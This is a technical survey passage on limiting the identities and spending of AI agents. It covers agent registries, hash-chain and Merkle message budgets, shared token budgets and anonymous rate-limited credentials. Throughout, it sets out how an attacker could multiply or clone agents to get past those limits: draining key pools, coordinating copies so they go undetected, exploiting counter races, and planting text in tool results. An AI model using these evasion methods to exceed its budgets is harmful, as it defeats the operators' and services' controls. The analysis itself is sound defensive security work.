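One question at IETF 127, held in San Francisco in November, was what a service needs to know about a subagent created by another agent. Flanagan argues that the service may need proof of the subagent's authority without needing to know who granted it. A separate session, AUDIT, considered how to trace actions that people delegate to agents. The IETF agenda excluded presentations of solutions and allotted half an hour to the scope and charter of the work, so a standard for tracing agents' actions is unlikely to be ready soon.

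The US standards agency NIST is also at an early stage. Its cybersecurity centre has published a concept paper on agent identity with five focus areas but, as Otsuka and colleagues note, no guidance on implementation. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began a broader initiative on agent standards in February. In August, NIST published *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), a post on why agents need a strong identity foundation.

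Limiting the number of identities per owner doesn't seem to be a priority in any of this work. Otsuka and colleagues judged the documents on authentication, authorisation, delegation, credential issuance and governance, but not on whether they set such a limit. One of the many individual drafts may contain one. But the main questions have been which agent is making a request and what it may do, and a service can answer both without knowing how many other agents the owner has.

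### The costs of a central registry

A registry that vouches for every agent learns a lot about their owners. In SAGA, an agent must return to the registry whenever its access token runs out. If Bob allows ten requests per token, a conversation of a hundred requests sends Alice's agent to the registry ten times. The registry can't read the messages, but it can tell that Alice's and Bob's agents are communicating heavily. Allowing more requests per token reveals less to the registry but lets a thief make more requests with a stolen token. In MAGIQ, the registry learns of every new session. Avizheh and colleagues try to minimise what it can infer, but they don't analyse how much it still learns.

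A SAGA name also reveals Alice's email address to everyone her agent contacts. BAID hides her name but publishes the list of her agents, so anyone who connects one of them to Alice can connect the rest. This defence conflicts with privacy because services can't easily count agents by owner unless they can see which agents belong together.

Identity checks exclude people who lack the required documents or accounts. SAGA also assumes that every agent has a public network address. Home routers and mobile networks often share one address among many devices, so some owners would need to rent a server or use a relay. If the registry wrongly closes Alice's account, she loses all her agents at once.

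An outage at SAGA's registry would prevent agents from starting new conversations, although they could keep using unexpired tokens. A leak would be less damaging than Moltbook's was, because the registry stores public keys, contact rules and hashed passphrases instead of the agents' secret keys. An intruder who could issue certificates would be much more dangerous. In the SAGA prototype, the certificate authority is part of the registry. Anyone who controlled both could certify a new key in Alice's name and use it to register agents, or create certificates for a thousand invented owners.

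Xu and colleagues avoid a central registry partly because they expect it to become a bottleneck. But SAGA's registry needs only 1.46 milliseconds to process a contact request, so one processor could handle more than 600 a second. AgentDID took about 6.5 seconds to authenticate an agent, mostly because it had to wait for the blockchain. AgentDID also still depends on authorities, because each agent keeps a list of the issuers it trusts, and a certificate is only as reliable as the issuer's checks.

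If there are *R* registries and each allows Mallory *K* agents, she can open an account at each and have *R* · *K* names without breaking any registry's rules. If one registry expels her, she can continue at the others. Syros and colleagues say that SAGA could support several registries, but they leave the protocols between them to future work. The registries could compare records to find duplicate owners, but this would spread personal information further. Until they do, lax checks at any one registry weaken the protection of a forum that accepts agents from all of them.

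## Budgets that all copies must share

A registry that can't tell Alice's agent from its copies can still limit what they do in total. Suppose Bob allows alice-calendar 100 requests. If the agent keeps count in its own memory, each copy Mallory makes has its own counter, so ten copies can send 1,000 requests. If Bob's agent or the registry keeps the count, the ten copies must share the same 100. This works only if the party that counts is honest and counts by name rather than by device or connection.

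The count must also be right when several requests arrive at once. A program that reads the remaining budget, approves a request and then records the new balance may approve two requests when the budget covers only one. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested this error with several sub-agents drawing on one budget. The sub-agents overspent in all 30 runs with the faulty counter, and in none with a counter that locked during each update. Khan found the same error in 11 entries of a catalogue of real budget overruns.

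### One-time keys and tokens in SAGA

In SAGA, the registry counts how many one-time keys each caller has taken, and the receiving agent counts the requests made with each access token. The receiving agent's owner sets the key limit in a contact policy, a list of rules that each pair a pattern of names with a number of keys. If several rules match a caller, the most specific one applies. In an example from Syros and colleagues, a company's calendar agent gets 15 keys under a rule that names it, although it also matches a rule for all the company's calendar agents that allows 10 and a rule for all the company's agents that allows 25.

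Contact then takes four steps:

1. Alice's agent asks the registry for one of Bob's one-time keys. The registry finds the rule, checks that Alice's agent has keys left, hands one over and lowers the count.
2. Alice's agent presents the key to Bob's agent. Each side combines its own secret key with the other's public key to compute the same shared secret.
3. Bob's agent creates a token that contains a random number, an issue time, an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and the public access key of Alice's agent. It encrypts the token with the shared secret and sends it.
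4. Alice's agent attaches the token to each request. Bob's agent checks that the token belongs to this caller, hasn't expired and has requests left.

Suppose Bob's rule is "\*@company.com:\*", which matches every agent at Alice's company. The rule allows each agent 10 keys, and each key yields a token that allows 10 requests, so Alice's agent can send 100 requests. Ten copies of her agent can't obtain an eleventh key, because the registry counts them all as one caller.

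The copies can use up the allowance faster, though. None of the four steps makes a caller finish one token before it asks for another key, so each copy could take a key and the ten could send all 100 requests within a minute. The allowance doesn't renew automatically, so once the copies have used it up, Alice's real agent can't start a new conversation with Bob's until Bob raises the limit.

Extra names are a bigger problem, because the rule gives 10 keys to each matching agent. If Mallory has an account at the company and registers twenty agents, they can claim 200 keys, enough for 2,000 requests. But Bob has to upload the keys in advance, and if he has uploaded only 100, ten of her agents can take them all. Mallory then gets 1,000 requests, and the registry turns away every honest caller that needs a new key, even one with its own rule. If Bob uploads another 100 keys, her other ten agents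 can take those.

Bob could reduce the damage by writing the rule as "\*@company.com:calendar". Agent names are unique, so each owner account can have only one agent that matches, and Mallory would need twenty accounts at the company. The registry could also set aside some keys for callers that Bob names individually.

### Eight attacks on SAGA

Syros and colleagues tested SAGA with eight adversarial agents, three of which have come up in earlier sections.

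| What the adversary tried | Result |
|---|---|
| Connecting without a valid certificate | The recipient refused the connection |
| Connecting without a one-time key or token | The recipient ended the session |
| Using an expired or exhausted token | The recipient closed the connection |
| Presenting another agent's registration | The signature check failed |
| Using a token issued to another agent | The recipient closed the connection |
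| Contacting an agent whose policy excluded it | The registry refused to issue a key |
| Registering copies of itself | The human check stopped it |
| Using a valid token | It worked until the token ran out |

A copy of Alice's agent has the right certificate, access key and tokens, like the last adversary. The tests show that the software enforces each rule against one adversarial agent at a time. Syros and colleagues didn't test what happens when many copies use the same token at once, or when an attacker uses many names to empty a pool of keys.

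### A chain of four messages

In MAGIQ, the registry counts the sessions between each pair of agents, and a hash chain counts the messages within a session. Suppose Alice allows her agent four messages to Bob's in session 71. The agent starts from a value *ρ*₀ and computes

*ρ*₁ = *H*(*ρ*₀, 1, 71, Bob)

*ρ*₂ = *H*(*ρ*₁, 2, 71, Bob)

*ρ*₃ = *H*(*ρ*₂, 3, 71, Bob)

*ρ*₄ = *H*(*ρ*₃, 4, 71, Bob)

Alice's software signs *ρ*₄ together with the number 4. The agent then reveals the values in reverse order, one per message.

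| Message | Value used | What Bob's agent checks | Messages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *ρ*₃, sent with *ρ*₄ | Alice's signature, and *H*(*ρ*₃, 4, 71, Bob) = *ρ*₄ | 3 |
| 2 | *ρ*₂ | *H*(*ρ*₂, 3, 71, Bob) = *ρ*₃ | 2 |
| 3 | *ρ*₁ | *H*(*ρ*₁, 2, 71, Bob) = *ρ*₂ | 1 |
| 4 | *ρ*₀ | *H*(*ρ*₀, 1, 71, Bob) = *ρ*₁ | 0 |

A fifth message would need a new chain with a new signature from Alice's software.

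If two copies share this session and both send *ρ*₁ as the third message, Bob's agent accepts only the one that arrives first. The copies could agree that one sends *ρ*₁ and the other *ρ*₀, but they would still have only four messages between them. Bob's agent could enforce the same limit with an ordinary counter and a signed statement of the four-message limit.

The session number and Bob's name inside the hash stop the copies from reusing the chain. Without them, one copy could show Carol's agent the signed *ρ*₄ and reveal the same four values, and Carol's agent wouldn't know that Bob's had already seen them. With Bob's name included, Carol's agent computes *H*(*ρ*₃, 4, 71, Carol), which doesn't match *ρ*₄. The session number also prevents the copies from using the chain with Bob's agent again next week.

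Alice's software also has to sign a chain for every session her agent opens, and a copy on Mallory's server can't do this with the agent's keys alone. The copy can use any chains signed before the theft, but to get more it has to reach Alice's device. If Mallory's malware is still on the laptop, it may be able to request the signatures, and the limit then depends on what Alice's software checks before it signs.

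### One budget for many peers

Suppose Alice asks her agent to arrange a dinner with Bob and Carol and allows it 16 messages in total. A single chain of 16 values wouldn't work, because Carol's agent couldn't tell which values Alice's agent had already used with Bob's agent. Separate chains would work, but Alice's software would have to sign each one.

Avizheh and colleagues solve this with a Merkle tree, which combines many values into one hash. Alice's agent makes four chains of four messages: one for Bob, one for Carol and two for the restaurant. Call the last values of these chains *E*₁ to *E*₄. Alice's software computes

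*U* = *H*(*E*₁, *E*₂)

*V* = *H*(*E*₃, *E*₄)

*root* = *H*(*U*, *V*)

and signs the root together with the chain length. When Alice's agent contacts Carol's, it sends *E*₂, *E*₁, *V* and the signed root. Carol's agent computes *H*(*H*(*E*₁, *E*₂), *V*) and checks that it equals the root. It now knows that Alice approved this chain, and it doesn't need to know how many messages the others have received. A tree with 1,024 chains would need only ten extra hashes for this check.

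The tree limits the whole task to 16 messages, and copies share the limit because each chain works with only one peer. For the same reason, messages left over from one peer can't be used with another. If Bob agrees after one message, Alice's agent can't use the three left in his chain to message the restaurant.

The agent also has to know in advance whom it will contact. For tasks where it can't know this, Avizheh and colleagues propose that Alice's software build the tree from one-time signing key pairs and give the agent the private keys. The agent can then make a chain for whichever peer it needs next and sign the end of the chain with an unused key.

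This is convenient, but it makes the agent responsible for part of the counting again. A one-time key isn't tied to a peer, so a corrupted agent could use the same key to sign one chain for Bob and another for Carol, and neither would notice. If the registry allowed enough sessions, an agent with four keys and 50 peers could send each peer 16 messages, or 800 in all instead of 16. Two uncoordinated copies might also reuse a key by accident. Avizheh and colleagues assume that "secure state management" prevents reuse, but a corrupted agent doesn't have to comply. The registry could prevent reuse by recording each one-time key when an agent first uses it and rejecting it after that.

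### What the theorem leaves out

MAGIQ's security theorem compares the protocol with an idealised session in which a trusted party counts the messages, reads a shared clock and ends the session when a budget runs out. The theorem assumes that nobody can forge the signatures, that the hash functions behave like random functions and that Mallory chose, before the protocol began, which agents to corrupt.

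MAGIQ's guarantee on message budgets holds if at least one of the two agents is honest. If Mallory controls both, they can ignore the count. This usually gains her little, since she could have connected them outside MAGIQ, but the owners may have to pay for the AI models their agents use.

The task model covers only one step of delegation. If Bob's agent consults five others before it replies, those conversations don't count towards Alice's budget of 16 messages. For tasks with several peers, the proof considers three cases: every agent is honest, only the coordinating agent is corrupt, or all the peers are corrupt. It doesn't cover a more likely attack, in which only some of the peers are corrupt.

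As written, the theorem doesn't establish a limit on the number of sessions. In the protocol, the registry refuses a session when its counter reaches zero. The idealised registry in the proof starts from the permitted number and subtracts one each time, but it checks only that the result is no higher than the starting number, so it would never refuse a session. This is probably a slip and easy to correct.

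### How much an attacker can still send

Limits of this kind multiply. If Mallory controls *I* identities, and each may contact *P* peers, with *S* sessions per peer and *M* messages per session, the most messages she can send is

*N* = *I* · *P* · *S* · *M*

A shared budget limits the total number of messages, however many copies are running. If alice-calendar has 50 contacts and may hold ten sessions of ten messages with each, its copies can send 5,000 messages in total, whether there is one copy or ten. If each copy kept its own counts, ten copies could send 50,000. If Mallory had twenty registered names with the same permissions, she could send 100,000, because each name would have its own budget.

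Even 5,000 messages may be far more than Alice intended. Each contact sees only 100, which may look normal. The registry could notice the total more easily, but SAGA and MAGIQ both count separately for each pair of agents. A daily limit on an agent's total new sessions would help, and the registry could enforce it without reading any messages. A Merkle budget also limits the total, but only for one task, so Alice's software has to limit the number of tasks too.

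### What the limits cost

The limits add little delay. In SAGA, the protocol took 0.165 seconds per token with the two agents and the registry on three continents, less than 0.6% of the time taken by any of the three test tasks. MAGIQ took slightly longer. Its share of the total time reached about 2% with the fastest recent models, mainly because those models finished the tasks sooner. Avizheh and colleagues compared the two systems with up to ten requests per token or session.

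| Measure | SAGA | MAGIQ |
|---|---|---|
| Registry's computation per token or session | 1.46 ms | 2.96 ms |
| Recipient's computation at the start | 1.83 ms | 4.71 ms |
| Caller's computation per request | 1.44 ms | 0.03 ms |
| Total delay added per token or session | 0.165 s | 0.176 s |
| Data to start a token or session | 2.12 KB | 88.65 KB |
| Data per request | 0.59 KB | 0.56 KB |

MAGIQ's main disadvantage is the 42-fold increase in data sent at the start, mostly due to quantum-resistant certificates and signatures. A task of 100 requests in groups of ten would transfer about 80 KB in SAGA and 943 KB in MAGIQ. A single MAGIQ session of 100 messages would reduce that to about 145 KB. With three agents, MAGIQ's added delay rose to 0.336 seconds.

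This overhead encourages owners to choose large quotas, but large quotas also help a thief. The next table applies SAGA's delay of 0.165 seconds per token to a conversation of 100 requests. The last column assumes that Mallory has one unused token for each of Alice's 50 contacts when Alice discovers the theft.

| Requests per token | Visits to the registry | Added delay | Requests Mallory can still send |
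|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 16.5 s | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.65 s | 500 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.165 s | 5,000 |

Ten requests per token seems a reasonable compromise for ordinary conversations. But Mallory's copies could collect several keys for each contact before Alice notices, and then the figures in the last column would be too low.

Syros and colleagues write that a token stops working when the stolen agent's owner deactivates the agent, or when the recipient's owner removes it from the contact list. However, the checks they describe for each request cover only the caller, the expiry time and the request count. The recipient would have to learn of the deactivation some other way, or it would keep accepting the token until it expired or reached its request limit.

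A short expiry time limits the damage however many tokens Mallory has collected, and renewals take fairly little computing. In MAGIQ, an agent that coordinates 15 others would need under three seconds of computing time a day to renew every session hourly, and about 175 seconds to renew them every minute. At 2.96 milliseconds per renewal, a registry could renew a session every minute for each of a million agents with about 50 processors. But expiry helps less the longer an owner takes to notice a theft, because the copies can keep renewing until then.

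### Budgets that outlast an agent's name

One message can do serious harm, as with the $12,000 order for a hall. Several papers from 2026 therefore propose limiting money or computing instead of messages. They also tie the budget to something other than the agent's name, so a new name doesn't bring a new allowance.

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, limit model tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies charge for. A trusted service, which they call the host, divides each job into subtasks in advance and gives every subtask an allowance once. If an agent restarts, changes its name or gives way to another agent, the subtask continues with whatever is left. All calls to models go through a gateway, which sets aside the highest possible cost before each call and returns the unused part afterwards. At every moment,

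*H* = spent + set aside + held by subtasks + unassigned + recovery

where *H* is the limit for the whole job. An interrupted subtask can draw on the recovery fund, which never refills.

Chen and colleagues tested this against an attacker who tampers with what the agent reads. When a tool returned 512 KiB of repetitive text, the agent used an average of 912,800 tokens without budgets and 77% fewer with them. When the attacker planted text in up to four tool results, the budgets reduced token use by 22.5%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 57% to 43%. Without an attack, the budgets didn't change the success rate or token use much. The tests didn't include clones or renamed agents, so protection against them depends on the design and on a host and gateway that Mallory can't corrupt. She could also get a new budget by starting a new job, unless Alice's account also limits new jobs.

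A budget can also grow by accident when a replacement worker takes over. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example with an allowance of two payments, one for each of two workers. The second worker makes its payment. The first sends its own, but the reply gets lost, so the controller assumes that the worker has failed and refunds its share. The second worker spends the refund, and then the first worker's payment goes through, bringing the total to three payments.

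Zhu and Wang keep the money reserved until the payment service confirms whether the payment happened. If the service never confirms either way, the money stays reserved permanently. They also prove that two groups of workers that have lost contact can't both be free to spend the same unit, since neither can tell whether the other already has. So if ten copies of an agent share $100 and must keep working when they can't reach a common counter, each has to receive its own share beforehand, such as $10. One copy may then run out while the others still have money.

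*Concordat* (2026), a software library for agent sessions, also splits the budget when one agent delegates to another, subtracting the sub-agent's allowance from the delegating agent's. An early version didn't exclude negative amounts, so an agent with $10 could hand over −$5 and end up with $15. Khan's library goes further by preventing a program that duplicates a budget from compiling. This prevents mistakes by honest programmers, but it can't stop Mallory from copying the whole running program, including its budget.

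*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes ceilings on such things as computing cost, irreversible actions and levels of delegation. These ceilings can only fall as authority passes from a person to an agent and on to its sub-agents. A ceiling alone wouldn't prevent overspending, because ten sub-agents with a $10 ceiling each could spend $100 in total. The infrastructure therefore also records what the session has done and checks this record before every action.

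All these budgets depend on one operator being able to see the whole job. In an open market, Mallory can register as many sellers as she likes. If a buyer's policy allows payments of up to *C* to each seller with a good reputation, *m* false sellers can take *m* · *C*. Good reputations are also cheap. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) cites a study of agent registries on three blockchains, where a single false review, costing between $0.0027 and $0.055, was enough to lift the typical rated agent above a common trust threshold.

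AgentValve limits the total by treating trust as credit. Each agent decides how much to risk on another, and a payment needs a path of sufficient credit from buyer to seller. Under the maximum-flow reputations described earlier, each of Mallory's thousand names could have the same good score. AgentValve avoids this weakness by reserving credit along the path when a payment goes through. If honest agents extend Mallory $20 of credit in all, a $20 payment to her first name leaves no credit for the other 999. Good or neutral feedback from the buyer releases the credit, and bad feedback removes it permanently.

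In simulations with up to 10,000 false identities, buyers' possible losses stayed within the fixed limit. A typical payment cost between 4 and 21 cents to authorise, which is acceptable when paying for a hall but not for a request worth a fraction of a cent. Mallory can also buy from honest sellers and leave bad feedback to destroy the credit between honest agents. Zhang and colleagues limit this damage to a fixed multiple of what she has paid honest sellers. The system also needs some honest agents that everyone trusts at the start, and the limit on what Mallory can take rises if honest agents extend credit carelessly.

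## Anonymous credentials with a usage limit

All the budgets so far require a party that can see whose requests it is counting, but some requests are private. Suppose a medical advice service offers each person 100 free questions a day, and Alice sends hers through an agent. The service has to refuse her 101st question, but it doesn't need to know that Alice asked about a rash on Monday, or that whoever asked about the rash also asked about antidepressants on Thursday.

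An anonymous credential lets the service enforce the limit without learning either fact. An issuer still has to check Alice's identity documents, which the service never sees, before giving her the credential. The issuer never sees her questions.

### Signing a token unseen

The simplest version uses blind signatures, which David Chaum proposed in the early 1980s for electronic money. An issuer checks Alice's identity and agrees to sign 100 tokens a day for her. For each token, her agent picks a random number *m*, which will be the token, and another random number *r* to hide it. It sends the issuer

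*m*′ = *m* · *r*^*e*

where *e* is the issuer's public exponent in the RSA signature scheme and all the arithmetic is modulo a large number. The issuer raises *m*′ to its secret exponent *d*, which undoes *e*, and returns

(*m*′)^*d* = *m*^*d* · *r*

The agent divides by *r* to get *m*^*d*, the issuer's signature on *m*. (Real systems hash and pad *m* first.) Since *r* could have been almost anything, the issuer learns nothing about *m* from *m*′, so it can't recognise the token later, even if the service hands over every token it receives. The service only has to check the signature and refuse any token it has already accepted.

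These tokens work like cinema tickets. Alice needs new ones every day, and anyone who holds one can use it.

A longer-lived credential saves the daily trip. The issuer blindly signs a secret number once. The agent never shows the number or the signature, and instead gives a zero-knowledge proof that it has both. With nothing more, a thousand copies of the agent could give such proofs all day, and the service couldn't tell that they all came from one credential. So the agent also has to send a pseudonym

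*P* = *F*(secret, service, day)

and prove that it computed *P* from the signed secret. *F* is a pseudorandom function, which means that its outputs look random to anyone without the secret, although the same inputs always give the same output. If the agent uses the credential twice at one service on one day, *P* repeats and the service notices. At another service, or on the next day, *P* is different and nobody can connect the two. Cryptographers often call such a value a nullifier. To allow 100 uses a day, the designer adds a use number from 0 to 99 to the inputs.

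If Alice obtains three credentials, she has three sets of pseudonyms and can ask 300 questions. The cryptography only limits how often each credential can be used, so the issuer has to limit how many credentials each person gets.

### A tag that names the cheat

A service that detects a repeated pseudonym can refuse the request, but it can't identify who reused it. It also has to detect the repeat before it answers, which is difficult when many services share one limit and don't exchange records in real time. *How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) solves both problems by making the second use of a pseudonym reveal its owner. Its motivating examples are sensors in cars that report on road conditions, and a million people playing an online game on one licence.

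In their scheme, Alice has a secret key *sk* and a public key *pk* = *g*^*sk*, where *g* is a fixed public number. The scheme then works as follows:

1. Alice and the issuer jointly choose a random seed *s* in such a way that only Alice learns it. The issuer blindly signs *sk* and *s* together. Alice's agent stores both, with the signature and a counter. Camenisch and colleagues call this package a dispenser, because it yields *n* "e-tokens" per period and refills itself when the next period starts.
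2. When the agent wants to use the service in period *t*, the service sends it a random number *R*.
3. The agent takes the next unused number *j* from 0 to *n* − 1 and sends a serial number *S* and a tag *E*:

   *S* = *F*(*s*, 0, *t*, *j*)

   *E* = *pk* · *F*(*s*, 1, *t*, *j*)^*R*

4. It proves in zero knowledge that *j* is within the limit, that *S* and *E* follow these formulas and that the issuer signed *sk* and *s*.
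5. The service records *S*, *E* and *R* in a database that it shares with the other services.

A dispenser has only *n* valid serial numbers in each period, so whoever makes *n* + 1 requests must repeat one. Suppose the database contains two entries with the same *S*. The seed, the period and *j* were the same both times, so *F*(*s*, 1, *t*, *j*) was too. Call it *f*. The two tags are

*E* = *pk* · *f*^*R*

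*E*′ = *pk* · *f*^*R*′

Dividing one by the other removes *pk*:

*E* / *E*′ = *f*^(*R* − *R*′)

Anyone with the two entries knows *R* and *R*′, and can therefore compute

*f* = (*E* / *E*′)^(1 / (*R* − *R*′))

*pk* = *E* / *f*^*R*

A single tag reveals nothing, because *f* looks random and hides *pk*. The calculation would also fail if *R* and *R*′ were equal, but an honest service almost never picks the same random number twice.

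The result is the owner's public key, which identifies the owner on record, as MAGIQ's certificates do, but not the copy that overspent. With an extension, the issuer and the services can also compute all the offender's other serial numbers, past and future.

Showing an e-token takes the user 35 exponentiations, or 13 if the limit is one per period. Exponentiations account for most of the computation in this kind of cryptography. An earlier scheme by Damgård, Dupont and Pedersen, which allowed only one use per period, needed 1,417 exponentiations to keep a cheat's chance of success to about one in a million.

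### A line through two points

The tag *E* is a straight line in disguise. Its exponent is *sk* plus *R* times a second unknown, and two points on a line are enough to find both. The rate-limiting nullifier, a later design from the Ethereum community, uses the line directly. Each member has a secret *a*. For every period, the member's software hashes *a* with the period's number to get a slope *b*. To send a message, it hashes the text to get *x*, computes

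*y* = *a* + *b* · *x*

and publishes *x*, *y* and a hash of *b*, which serves as the nullifier. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the numbers are correct and that *a* belongs to a registered member.

Suppose the first message gives the point (2, 17). The secret could be 17 with a slope of 0, or 7 with a slope of 5, or anything else that fits. If the member sends a second message in the same period and it gives (3, 22), the slope must be

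*b* = (22 − 17) / (3 − 2) = 5

and the secret is

*a* = 17 − 5 · 2 = 7

Real systems do this modulo a large prime, so nobody can narrow down *a* from one point by guessing. The slope changes each period, so points from different periods can't be combined. To allow several messages per period, the software includes a use number in the hash, which gives a different line for each use.

Reusing an e-token reveals the offender's public key, which identifies the offender but doesn't let anyone act in their place. Two points on a line reveal the secret *a* itself. In networks where members put down a deposit, whoever computes *a* can claim the money, so the punishment doesn't need an issuer or a court. A member whose software crashes and sends two different messages by mistake can lose their deposit too.

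### Copies that keep count together

Suppose Mallory steals Alice's dispenser and copies it to ten servers. If the copies don't coordinate, each starts from the same counter. The second copy to ask the medical service a question repeats the first copy's serial number, and the service computes *pk*. That key belongs to Alice, so she appears to have cheated.

If the copies divide the numbers in advance, with the first taking 0 to 9, the second 10 to 19 and so on, they can ask 100 questions a day without repeating a serial number. The service then receives exactly what a single agent would have sent. Camenisch and colleagues define anonymity by comparing real users with a simulator that has neither keys nor information about whose dispenser it is imitating. As long as no dispenser exceeds its limit, even an issuer and services that pool their records must be unable to tell real users from the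 simulator. They therefore can't detect synchronised copies, since a test that distinguished ten copies staying within the limit from one agent would also distinguish some real users from the simulator.

Mallory still has to avoid the numbers used by Alice's own agent, which draws from the same dispenser. If Alice asks about five questions a day, Mallory's copies can start at 99 and work downwards, and Alice may never find out, because e-tokens detect overuse but not copying. The limit still holds, as it does when copies share a named agent's budget.

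Honest agents can repeat a serial number too. An operator might restore Alice's agent from yesterday's backup, with yesterday's counter. Camenisch and colleagues therefore offer a more forgiving version that tolerates up to *m* repeats, which they call glitches, over a longer interval such as a year. The agent sends another tag that works like *E* but hides a pseudonym for that year in place of *pk*. A repeat reveals the pseudonym, so services can count one owner's glitches without knowing who the owner is. The agent also multiplies *E* by *m* extra factors:

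*E* = *pk* · *f*₁^*ρ*₁ · … · *f*ₘ^*ρ*ₘ · *f*^*R*

The bases *f*₁ to *f*ₘ stay the same all year, and the agent and the service choose new random exponents each time. Each repeat adds two equations and one unknown, so it takes *m* + 1 repeats to find *pk* and the *m* extra bases. If *m* is 3, Alice stays anonymous after three restored backups, but the fourth reveals her identity.

A dishonest service could also make an agent repeat serial numbers by lying about the date. If the service tells Alice's agent on Thursday that it is Monday, the agent may produce Monday's serial numbers again, and the service can work out who she is. The agent can refuse any period earlier than the last one it recorded, but an agent restored from a backup has no record of the periods since the backup was made.

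### Privacy Pass and the end of ARC

The most widely used anonymous tokens are simpler than these schemes. Privacy Pass dates from 2018, when it let users of the anonymity network Tor skip some of the puzzles set by the hosting company Cloudflare. The IETF published its specifications in June 2024. Mozilla (2026) reports that Apple uses it for Private Relay and Private Cloud Compute, Chrome uses it to hide network addresses, and Kagi uses it for private search. In each case, a few parties agreed beforehand who would issue tokens and who would accept them. With Apple's Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, a device also gets a limited batch of tokens to use on ordinary websites, but only if the manufacturer vouches for the device and its software.

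A batch of 100 tokens requires 100 signatures. Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials, or ARC, was designed to replace the batch with a single credential. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) describes a credential that a client can present a fixed number of times without anyone being able to link the presentations. According to the IETF's *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2025), the Privacy Pass working group adopted the proposal in October 2025, on condition that a panel of cryptographers approved it before the final stage.

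The group gave up on ARC on 22 July 2026 because nobody had found an attractive version that would stay unlinkable against a quantum computer, according to the history of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026). Someone could record presentations today and link them once such a computer exists. The group said it would look for alternatives without this weakness. Blind RSA tokens already avoid it because *r* hides *m* however much computing power the issuer has, although a quantum computer could forge new tokens.

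The decision also affected a design for agents. In April, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) had proposed that operators register their agents with an "attester", which might check that the operator is a real company or has paid $100. When an agent visits a new site, it proves in zero knowledge that it has an attestation. It also sends a nullifier computed for that site's domain name and the current period, which limits it to one credential per site in each period. The agent then uses this credential, which was to be an ARC credential, for every request up to the site's limit. Rescorla and Barnes call ARC only one possible implementation, so the design could use another component instead. The main drawback for sites is that they can't ban or audit an individual agent and can only stop accepting its attester.

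A broader proposal, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), came out of a May 2026 workshop where Mozilla worked with Cloudflare, Chrome and others. Any site that can link its users to something scarce, such as a paid subscription or a verified phone number, can act as an "anchor" and issue them endorsements. A user's browser exchanges an endorsement for a credential from a "moderator", which sets the limits for one or more sites. The moderator learns only that one of its trusted anchors endorsed the user. An agent can use its user's credentials, in which case the user bears the consequences of the agent's actions, or the agent's operator can set up an anchor for it.

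Hiding the anchor makes life easier for Mallory. A moderator that trusts both a bank and an email provider can't tell which of them vouched for a newcomer, so it has to offer everyone the starting allowance it would give the weaker one's users. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, the technical draft behind PACT, put the resulting exposure at

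*X* · *E*

where *X* is the number of requests a user can make before the moderator withdraws a credential, and *E* here is the number of endorsements the user holds. With 50 email accounts that each bring one endorsement, and 100 requests per credential, Mallory gets 5,000 requests. Mozilla suggests that moderators could measure how much abuse comes from each anchor in total, using encrypted reports that don't expose individuals, and drop the worst.

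MoLE handles copies differently than e-tokens do. Each credential works only once. When the agent presents it, the moderator tests a hidden value inside, such as a remaining balance, and returns a new credential with the value adjusted. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026) describes a draft protocol for issuing tokens that can do this. If ten copies start with the same credential, the first to present it receives the replacement and the other nine are left with one that no longer works. Mallory's copies can share the latest replacement, but they still have only one balance between them. The moderator blocks excess use immediately, without revealing anyone's identity. But if Mallory's copy presents the credential before Alice's agent does, the moderator refuses Alice's agent and can't tell her what happened, because nothing connects the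 credential to her.

Neither design is close to general use by agents. MoLE is an individual draft that no IETF group has adopted, and Mozilla writes that PACT still needs rigorous privacy and security analysis.

### One credential per person

Subscriptions and phone numbers limit Mallory only by their price. A stricter issuer would give each person only one credential. In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials" that work this way, with each issuer giving at most one to each eligible person. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, describes their proposal as a concept that has not been deployed and notes that it does not name an issuer.

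The company World has built an issuer that uses devices to scan a person's iris. The person can then prove to a service that they are a unique human, with a different nullifier for each context. World says it has verified about 18 million people, roughly 0.2% of the world's population. Its AgentKit is meant to extend the proof to agents, so that an agent can show that a verified person is behind it. A service that receives the same nullifier from all of one person's agents can count them together.

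Iris checks become harder as they succeed, because the system has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. If it wrongly matches two different people with probability *p*, it turns away an honest newcomer with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

where *N* is the number of people enrolled. With *p* at one in a billion and 18 million people, that is 1.8% of newcomers. With 8 billion people, it is nearly all of them, and reducing it to one in a thousand would require *p* to be about one in 8 trillion. A looser threshold for what counts as a different eye would reject fewer honest people but let more people enrol twice. People also have reasons to refuse that better accuracy wouldn't remove. Enrolment is in the hands of one private operator, and nobody can replace an iris if the data leaks.

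Porcelli would rather rely on governments, which already keep lists of people. EU law requires every member state to offer a free digital identity wallet by December 2026, with identity data that is unique to each person within that state. In the Clear Human Web, a person's wallet shows this data to a token issuer once per period, without disclosing the person's name or any other attribute. The issuer blindly signs *k* tokens, and the person's browser or agent spends one to open a session on a site. The scheme limits how many sessions a person and their agents can open, but it doesn't separate people from software, because an agent may use its owner's tokens.

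If a site accepts several issuers, the number of visitors that one person can appear to be is at most

*k*₁ + *k*₂ + …

where each term is one issuer's allowance. This is a loose limit. An honest person needs enough tokens for every site they visit in the period, since reusing one would link the visits, but a cheat can spend all of them on a single site. Suppose a site accepts two issuers that each give 100 tokens, and allows 60 pages a minute in sessions of an hour. One person's programs could then fetch 720,000 pages. Setting *k* to 1 would require a pseudonym for each site instead of tokens, and the wallets don't yet support the necessary proofs.

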